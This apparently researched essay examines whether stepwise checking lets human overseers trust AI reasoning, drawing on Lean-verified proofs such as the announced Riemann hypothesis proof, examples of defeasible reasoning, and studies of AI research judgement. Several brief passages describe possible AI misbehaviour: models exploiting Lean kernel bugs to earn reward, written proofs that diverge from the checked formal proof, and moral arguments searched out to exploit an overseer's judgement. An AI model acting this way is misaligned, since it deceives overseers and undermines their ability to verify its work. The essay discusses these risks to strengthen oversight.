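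The developers' longer-term answer is a kernel with its own proof of correctness. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) describes one called con-leche, which Claude wrote and proved consistent under Joachim Breitner's supervision. The proof rules out programming mistakes that would let con-leche accept a contradiction. But it assumes that set theory is consistent, and the official Lean kernel checked it, so a bad enough bug in that kernel could in principle have let a faulty proof through. The software that turns con-leche into a running program might also have bugs. To guard against those, Breitner used AI to translate con-leche into another programming language, and a second proof connects the two versions.

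Breitner (2026) says in *Riemann con leche* that he hasn't yet seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean without being asked. An overseer shouldn't rely on that continuing, because rewarding a model whenever Lean accepts its proof also rewards it for finding and exploiting such bugs.

### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis is about the zeta function, which encodes how the prime numbers are distributed. The hypothesis is that, apart from some well-understood exceptions, the function equals zero only at complex numbers whose real part is 1/2. Mathlib's version, which is a few lines long, is that if ζ(s) = 0 and s is neither 1 nor one of −2, −4, −6 and so on, then the real part of s is 1/2. It excludes 1 because the zeta function is infinite there, while every function in Lean must have a value everywhere.

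On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes his note at length. In it, Alpöge says that he set up the right situation by analogy with a simpler one, and that Claude then far outpaced him. The same method proved the generalised hypothesis for a wider family of functions, the Dirichlet L-functions.

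Alpöge published a four-page note and about 17 million lines of Lean, but no written proof. He joked in the note that a written version would run to more than 250,000 pages, and many people repeated the number. Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that Alpöge admitted the joke three days later and puts the real length at about 60,000 pages. VnExpress (2026), in *Trò đùa của nhà nghiên cứu Anthropic gây phẫn nộ*, reports that the joke angered mathematicians. The correction makes little difference to an overseer, because reading 60,000 pages at half an hour a page would still take 15 years of full-time work.

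### What computers checked

Within a day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) declared the proof correct. Dozens of people had compiled the code. Two independent tools had confirmed that the theorem it proves is exactly Mathlib's statement. Several kernels, including con-leche and its translation, had accepted the exported proof.

Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo ran his own checks and reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that all 175,187 files compiled and that the five main theorems depend only on the three standard axioms. The up-to-date version of nanoda checked the 1,484,729 definitions and results behind those theorems and found no errors. Rubinstein used Claude to run these checks, so it matters that he published his scripts and that Andrew Sutherland at MIT and others have posted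 checks of their own.

### What people examined

The statement was the most important thing people examined. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) describes its addition to Mathlib, more than a year before Alpöge's announcement. This is reassuring because the statement's writers can't have tailored it to his proof, and experts in both Lean and number theory had vetted it.

The definitions for Dirichlet L-functions deserved more suspicion, because three of them came with the release. Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* goes through the formal statements and works out what each clause excludes. Two of the three depend on a strict inequality, without which they would also cover actual zeros with real part 0 and so be false. One wrong symbol in about twenty lines could have changed what 17 million lines proved.

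People have made less progress with the argument itself. Rubinstein's guide to it, written with the help of three AI systems, had reached 265 pages by 22 November. It reduces the Riemann hypothesis to 13 simpler claims, none of which it proves outright. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) divides the argument into 14 parts and links each to the code. The argument's final deductions were checked separately, but its central estimate draws on a large amount of modern number theory, and the people mapping the argument had mostly just read the steps behind that estimate.

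On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again with Claude, released two shorter versions of the proof, one of about 76,000 lines and a more readable one of 300,000. Both prove the same five theorems as the original. Cutts (2026), in *AI is turning math into a science*, estimates that just reading the original 17 million lines would take more than 13 work-years. At the same speed, the shortest version would take about 16 working days to read, though understanding it would take far longer. Because the theorem statements were identical and the kernels could check the new proof from scratch, nobody had to compare the two arguments to be sure that the shorter one was right.

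### OpenAI's 722 papers

Most AI-written mathematics has had much less scrutiny. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 papers claiming new results. Its models took an average of three hours on each, or 2,166 hours in total, which is about a year of full-time work for one person. Dana Moshkovitz and other specialists needed several weeks to understand one of OpenAI's proofs. Most of the papers are probably easier, but if each took three weeks, one specialist would need about 42 years to read them all.

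According to Buzzard, about 45% of the papers came with some Lean code. OpenAI has retracted three of those without code because of a sign error. The papers with code aren't necessarily safe either, because the code doesn't always cover the main result. Buzzard counts about 38 cases in which it doesn't even state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's conjecture, a question in algebra that had been open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is only the paper's Corollary 5.4. OpenAI never claimed otherwise, so readers would be misled only if they assumed that any paper with Lean code had been verified.

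In mid-November, Buzzard wrote that nobody had yet systematically run the necessary checks on many of the other papers, though he had no reason to expect the papers to fail. Some checks need a powerful computer. When Anthropic asked him to look at its proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, his own machine ran out of memory, and he couldn't compile the code until the company lent him one with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

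### Is it a proof if nobody can read it?

Benjamin Friedman, a mathematician at the Université du Québec à Montréal, believes results that Lean has verified. But in *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026), he calls this belief "basically an appeal to authority". He says he doesn't know that OpenAI's results are true until he has studied them and convinced himself.

Friedman sees deduction as a dialogue between a prover and a sceptic who accepts nothing unless compelled to, an idea he takes from the philosopher Catarina Dutilh Novaes. Lean automates the sceptic, but a human sceptic also gains insight from the exchange that a certificate from Lean doesn't provide. For example, if you try to picture a straight line crossing a circle three times, you will fail, and start to see why it can't happen.

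He is right that most people who believe the Riemann proof are taking somebody's word for it, but they do the same with nearly every theorem outside their own field. Lean's result is also unusually easy to test, since anyone with a large enough computer can repeat the check or write a new checker. But not everyone has such a computer (Buzzard borrowed his), and people who can't run the code or read the statement are still relying on authority.

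The computer scientists Richard DeMillo and Richard Lipton argued in November 2026 that proofs become knowledge through human criticism. The Riemann proof received a lot of criticism in its first week, but it concerned the statement, the axioms and the kernels instead of the argument. The classification of finite simple groups supports their view better, because a kernel has accepted the proof but no one has yet criticized the definitions.

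In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, De Toffoli and Duede argue that a proof should be more than correct. An ordinary proof is special, they say, because you can in principle go through it yourself, which gives you a reason to believe the theorem that doesn't depend on anyone's word. For this to work, people must be able to understand the proof and share it. Cutts quotes a blunter view from the mathematician Jordan Ellenberg, who said a year before Alpöge's announcement that an enormous Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis wouldn't be a proof at all.

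Part of this is a disagreement about the word "proof". Whether or not we call Alpöge's code a proof, it gives very strong evidence that the Riemann hypothesis is true, and strong evidence is what an overseer needs when deciding whether to accept a conclusion.

Marco Trombetti, a mathematician in Naples, gave the natural reply two months before the Riemann announcement. In *ProofForum*, Trombetti (2026) says that formal proof is excellent at certifying correctness, while written mathematics passes understanding from one person to another. He wants both, and proposes a public site where people would examine AI-written proofs and turn them into something others can learn from. The Lean and Mathlib communities took a similar position when they certified the Riemann proof and said they looked forward to work that would explain its ideas.

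Events on the day of the announcement support Trombetti's distinction, because a readable but apparently flawed proof appeared alongside the correct but almost unreadable one. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, reports that Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted a 940-page draft proof of the generalised hypothesis. Alessandro Masullo had written it without AI, and another mathematician had been reading it for months. Within about eight hours, several people using AI models had reported problems in it.

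A model can also supply a written proof that doesn't match its formal one. Torres summarises a paper in which Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen show this for OpenAI's result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. Lean's certificate then covers only the formal proof, so an overseer who carefully reads the written one may understand a proof that no software has checked.

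## Does stepwise checking work outside mathematics?

A valid proof stays valid whatever anyone learns later. Most reasoning about the world is defeasible, meaning that new facts can undermine it. One example is the earlier step from two trials of iron supplements to advice to take iron.

Suppose a model is investigating why 30 of the 80 guests at a wedding fell ill. It reports that 27 of the 30 ate the chicken, and infers that the chicken probably made them ill. An overseer who knows only this should accept the step. The model then finds that 45 of the 50 healthy guests also ate the chicken. This means 27 of the 72 guests who ate it fell ill, as did three of the eight who didn't, and both rates are 37.5%. The overseer no longer has any reason to blame the chicken, even though the original facts are still true and the overseer was right to accept the step.

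### Withdrawing an accepted claim

Logicians call deduction monotonic because extra premises never invalidate a conclusion that already follows. An overseer checking a proof therefore has to remove an accepted claim only if someone made a mistake. When steps are defeasible, a new true claim can force the overseer to remove an earlier one even if nobody made a mistake.

The induction that justifies local checking also fails, because it requires steps that never lead from truth to falsehood. The order of the steps starts to matter too. A checker will accept the claim about the chicken if the model stops before looking at the healthy guests' meals, but not if the model reports those meals first.

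The overseer can limit the damage by recording what each claim rests on:

| Claim | Support |
|---|---|
| 1. Of the 80 guests, 30 fell ill | Premise |
| 2. Of those 30, 27 ate the chicken | Premise |
| 3. The kitchen's fridge was at 12°C | Premise |
| 4. The chicken probably made them ill | 1 and 2 |
| 5. The supplier should recall the chicken | 4 |
| 6. The kitchen should stay closed for now | 4, or 3 alone |

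When the overseer learns the new fact, he or she withdraws claim 4 and also withdraws claim 5, which has no other support. Claim 6 stays, because the warm fridge is reason enough to keep the kitchen closed. Without the record, the overseer would have to reread everything after claim 4. Programs called truth maintenance systems have kept records like this since the 1970s.

The record shows what to withdraw once claim 4 is defeated, but somebody still has to notice that the healthy guests' meals defeat it. In a long investigation, each new fact might undermine any of the earlier defeasible steps. It would help if the model had to state what would defeat each of these steps. For claim 4, that would be healthy guests eating the chicken as often as sick ones, and the overseer could then ask whether anyone had checked. But a misleading model could leave out the exception that matters, and people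 are bad at noticing omissions, as Ought's film-review experiment showed.

### Words that change meaning along the way

Here is an argument about a woman who gives a kidney to a stranger:

1. She did what she most wanted to do, or she wouldn't have done it.
2. People who do what they most want are acting selfishly.
3. So she acted selfishly.
4. Selfish acts deserve no praise.
5. So her gift deserves no praise.

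Line 2 is true only if "selfishly" means acting on one's own desires, while line 4 is plausible only if "selfish" means ignoring other people's interests. Someone who reads one line at a time will probably take the word in whichever sense makes that line plausible. If different people judge lines 2 and 4, nobody may notice that its meaning has changed.

The remedy is to add a definition to the accepted list when the argument first depends on a word, and to substitute that definition wherever the word appears again. Line 4 then becomes "Acts that people do because they want to do them deserve no praise", which few people would accept.

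Smaller changes are harder to catch. A model might write that a drug helped some patients in a trial, then that it helped patients in the trial, then that it helps patients, and finally that it works. Each sentence differs only slightly from the one before, but the last is a much stronger claim than the first.

The ancient paradox of the heap is an extreme case. If ten thousand grains of sand make a heap, and removing one grain never turns a heap into something else, then the single grain left after 9,999 removals is still a heap. Some philosophers think a heap stops being one at an exact number of grains, though nobody can know that number, so exactly one step is false. Others think "this is a heap" becomes slightly less true with each grain removed. If they are right, it makes little sense to ask an overseer for the first wrong step.

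The same thing happens with quantities. A dose 1% larger than a harmless dose seems harmless too, but 70 such increases turn 100 mg into more than 200 mg, and 232 turn it into more than 1,000 mg. An overseer can catch this by comparing each claim with the starting point as well as with the previous claim. The overseer can also keep a running total of numerical tolerances on the list, since 50 roundings of up to 0.01 each can shift a sum by as much as 0.5. Changes in wording can't be added up this way, so the overseer has to go back to the original sentence from time to time.

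### When every step seems right but the conclusion seems wrong

The philosopher Derek Parfit devised a well-known moral argument of this kind. In a version with numbers, a world contains 100 people with excellent lives, at a welfare level of 100. Adding 100 people at level 40, whose lives are worth living and who harm nobody, doesn't seem to make the world worse. A world with all 200 people at level 75 seems better than this enlarged world, because the average is higher (75 instead of 70) and everyone is equally well off. It follows that 200 people at level 75 are at least as good as 100 people at level 100.

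Repeating the two comparisons in the same proportions doubles the population and cuts the welfare level by a quarter each time. After 16 rounds, about 6.6 million people live at level 1, with lives barely worth living. If every comparison was right, this world is at least as good as the first. Parfit called this sort of conclusion repugnant, and most people agree.

One reason to accept the conclusion anyway is that our reaction to it may be the weakest evidence in the argument. Nobody can picture 6.6 million lives or clearly imagine a life at level 1, whereas the individual comparisons are fairly simple. Moral feelings have also often been wrong, and an overseer who rejects every unwelcome conclusion can't learn from the moral arguments that would correct them. In 1792 Thomas Taylor parodied Mary Wollstonecraft's case for women's rights by arguing that similar reasoning would give rights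 to animals. He meant this as a refutation, but many people now accept both conclusions.

The case for rejecting a step starts from the fact that a false conclusion means something earlier in the argument is wrong. Suppose an overseer gives the conclusion a 5% chance of being true, and the argument consists of 32 comparisons plus the assumption that "at least as good as" carries over from one to the next. If all 33 parts are right, the conclusion is true, so the chance that they are all right is at most 5%. Their individual chances of being wrong must then add up to at least 95%, or about 3% each on average. The overseer can therefore reject the conclusion while being about 97% sure of every part.

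That is a little too optimistic, because the 32 comparisons apply only two principles. If the overseer thinks each principle holds either everywhere or nowhere, the overseer has only three things to doubt, and those doubts must average nearly 32%. Some philosophers avoid this by restricting a principle. They might say, for instance, that adding people is harmless only when the new lives are much better than barely worth living.

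In mathematics, a checked proof should outweigh a feeling that the theorem is false. In ethics, people judge the steps and the conclusion in much the same way, by how plausible they seem, so neither automatically outweighs the other. The argument's source also matters, because a model that can try thousands of moral arguments may find one whose steps all pass because it exploits a weakness in the overseer's judgement. If such a search produces a repugnant conclusion, it seems better to treat that as evidence against a step, at least until people have examined the principles separately. The overseer is then in roughly the same position as someone facing an obfuscated argument, fairly sure that it contains a fault but unable to say where.

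### How Ought found and repaired failing steps

Overseers have firmer evidence to check against when a model answers questions about research papers. *Iterated Decomposition* (Reppert, Rachbach and colleagues, 2023) describes how Ought improved programs that divided such questions among several calls to a language model. The developers started with a simple division, ran it on papers for which they already had the correct answers, and looked for wrong results. They then used a viewer called ICE to inspect each call's inputs and outputs, repaired the part that had failed, and ran the program again.

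One task was to say whether a medical trial had used a placebo and, if so, to describe it. Ought's existing program chose the most relevant paragraph of the trial's paper and asked a model to answer from that paragraph alone. It was wrong about whether there was a placebo in 14 of 48 trials, and all 14 had used one. In ten of them, the selected paragraph contained no evidence of a placebo. In the other four, the paragraph mentioned a placebo without fully describing it, and the model failed to conclude that one had been used.

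The developers added two lines of reasoning modelled on their own. One identified each group of patients in the trial and asked whether any group had received a placebo. The other asked the placebo question about each paragraph separately and combined the answers. Accuracy rose from 71% to 98%, but the records showed that nearly all of the improvement came from the paragraph-by-paragraph method. Reasoning about the groups repeatedly ended in uncertainty about whether patients could tell which group they were in. A developer who had seen only the final score might have credited the improvement to the wrong line of reasoning.

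| Task | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Was there a placebo? | 71% | 98% |
| Describe the placebo | 25% | 65% |
| Identify the experiments | 40% | 70% |
| Identify the groups in each trial | 55% | 86% |
| How well did patients follow the treatment? | 53% | 70% |
| Questions about language-processing papers | 38% | 69% |

The developers could also estimate how much a single fix would help. On the question about following the treatment, the original program's accuracy rose from 53% to 77% when they gave it the right passages, so choosing passages was the main problem but not the only one.

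The figures come from small tests of 2022 models. The placebo descriptions covered only 20 trials, and simply searching for words such as "placebo" and "open-label" gave the correct yes-or-no answer 94% of the time (though it gave a correct description of only 10% of the placebos). More importantly for an overseer, the developers always had the right answer, so they knew that a chain had failed before they looked for the failing step. Someone supervising a new conclusion has no such warning. Getting every part right may not be enough either. Reppert and colleagues cite a finding by Press and colleagues that models got about 40% of questions wrong even when they had answered all the sub-questions correctly.

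### Checking each step against a document

*SAFE* (Kwon, Yoon and Hwang, 2026) tested a method that catches errors while the model is still reasoning. The questions require facts from several documents. For example, to find where a film's director was born, a model has to find the director in one passage and the birthplace in another. Each step states one relation between two things, such as a film and its director, and a separate AI verifier checks whether the passages support it. If they don't, the verifier explains the fault and the model tries again, up to three times.

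On 3,000 questions from three collections, this raised accuracy by an average of 8.8 percentage points over the best alternative. When the models were asked to check their own steps, average accuracy fell from 76.7% without any checking to 75.2%, and one model dropped from 80.7% to 75.1%.

This is good evidence that stepwise checking can work outside mathematics when each step can be checked against a text. The researchers made the steps easier to check by discarding the 3% to 14% of questions in each collection for which they could find no fully supported route to the answer. The verifier also treats the passages as true and complete. In the wedding example, it could confirm that 27 of the sick guests ate the chicken, but it wouldn't check what the healthy guests had eaten unless a passage mentioned it.

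### Argument networks and the test of contradiction

Argument networks are a proposed way to judge claims that can't be settled by consulting a document. An AI would divide its case into small pieces, each with its own assumptions, reasoning and conclusion. Reviewers would judge each piece without seeing the others, and preferably without knowing the topic of the whole argument. In practice, software would predict most of their verdicts, and a scoring rule would combine the predictions, with special emphasis on reviewers who are hard to fool. The rule could also use predicted answers to questions about the wording, such as whether a term is clear, which might reveal the two meanings of "selfish".

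The most original part tests the scoring rule itself. An AI builds the highest-scoring network it can for a claim, then does the same for the opposite claim. If both networks score well, the rule is unreliable, and people can learn this without knowing which claim is true. Other AIs would compete to suggest better rules, within limits that people set. Without those limits, an AI could pass the test by proposing a rule that simply gives low scores to one side.

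The proposal depends on large assumptions. Software must predict human verdicts accurately and detect when it can't. The AI must try equally hard on both sides, and the proposal leaves open how to ensure this. Important arguments must also be divisible into pieces that a careful person can understand.

Even if all this holds, a lack of contradictions doesn't guarantee truth. If every reviewer believed that heavy objects fall faster than light ones in a vacuum, a network for that claim could score well and one against it could score badly, and the test wouldn't detect the error.

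Applying the test to Parfit's argument would probably reveal a contradiction. One network could follow his comparisons to the conclusion that the crowded world is better. Another could reach the opposite conclusion from the widely shared judgement that no number of barely worthwhile lives is as good as 100 excellent ones. An overseer would learn that people's moral judgements conflict here, but not which to give up. According to the proposal itself, the method may work only in fields with precise terms, such as mathematics and computer science.

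### Growing a set of values one statement at a time

Another proposal, ideological inference engines, would use stepwise inference to extend a description of human values. People write an initial set of statements. A language model generates similar ones, and a second model measures how strongly the existing set supports each of them. Statements with enough support join the set, so later candidates are measured against them too. Another component estimates how well an AI's behaviour fits the whole set, and this estimate forms part of the AI's reward during training.

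For example, "keep your promises" and "don't harm people who trust you" might support "a doctor shouldn't reveal what a patient says in confidence". That is a sensible addition, but it is wrong when a patient threatens to kill someone. Screening new statements won't correct one already accepted, so the engine would also need a way to withdraw statements, like the record in the wedding investigation.

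The proposal allows the initial statements to be inconsistent, because human values are inconsistent. This is realistic, but anything follows from a contradiction, so the engine can't use ordinary entailment to test new statements. It has to rely on a looser notion of support, and a long series of loosely supported additions can drift as far as in the example of the drug that helped some patients.

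The proposal mainly assumes that a small set of statements contains enough information to work out the rest, given enough computing power. It acknowledges that this may be false and compares the problem to enlarging a blurred photograph, where many sharp pictures would produce the same blur. It also assumes that software can measure whether behaviour fits a written value, and that other training goals won't outweigh this one. The designers of such an engine could look for weak spots by removing some statements and checking whether the rest still forbid the same behaviour.

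Both ideas remain proposals without experiments to support them.

### Can AI models judge whole research proposals?

If AI systems are to take over research on AI safety, something has to judge which of their ideas are worth pursuing. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), published in August, tested how well models can do this. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals for experiments. Ten people with six months to four years of experience in AI safety research scored them, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

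Before the discussions, people's preferences matched those of other researchers only 53% of the time, barely better than chance. Revised judgements in which a researcher expressed strong confidence matched 68% of the time. Baig and colleagues then kept only the 92 pairs of proposals that a confident researcher had scored at least two points apart on a five-point scale. They estimated that an experienced researcher would agree with the chosen answer for these pairs 77% of the time.

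The best model, Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time. Guessing on 92 pairs would usually give a score between 40% and 60%, so even this result is barely distinguishable from chance. The other models did no better than guessing.

A reader of *TASTE* objected that neither side had a fair chance. The researchers averaged about ten minutes per proposal, including discussion, while Fable 5 wrote little reasoning and couldn't search the web. More reasoning did help Fable 5, which scored 48% at its lowest effort setting. The models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that prompted it, and reversing the order of two proposals could change a model's stated probability by up to 25 percentage points.

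### What this says about single steps

A preference between two proposals combines many smaller judgements, so a wrong preference doesn't show which judgement was wrong. A model might correctly judge that one experiment is feasible and the other more original, but weigh feasibility and originality differently from the researchers. A model can also reach the right preference for poor reasons. When Baig and colleagues gave models examples of earlier preferences, the models often looked for techniques that particular researchers liked instead of judging the ideas.

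The recorded discussions are more informative because they show why people disagreed. In 17% of cases one person had misread the proposal, in 6% both found the text confusing, and in 9% one didn't know about relevant earlier work. Stepwise checking could plausibly fix these problems, since each concerns a particular sentence or fact. In another 23%, the researchers had different expectations about the world, such as how well a technique would carry over to new cases. Writing the expectation down as a premise would expose the disagreement but not resolve it. In 21%, they weighed importance, novelty and feasibility differently, and checking whether a step follows won't determine which weights they should use.

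Models do much better when an experiment can settle the question. In *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026), models worked on eight AI research problems by designing experiments, while a separate AI wrote the code and reported the results. The best of 20 models, Opus 5.5, beat the expert baseline and used computing power about 2.3 times as efficiently (plausible range 1.15 to 4.37). Models in that test could try an idea, see it fail and change course, whereas those in *TASTE* had to judge a plan before anyone had run it, as an overseer often must.

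A more direct test would be to ask researchers and models about the separate claims in a proposal, such as whether an attack that works on a small model should also work on a large one. If people agreed much more often about those claims than about whole proposals, that would be a good reason to check research plans step by step.
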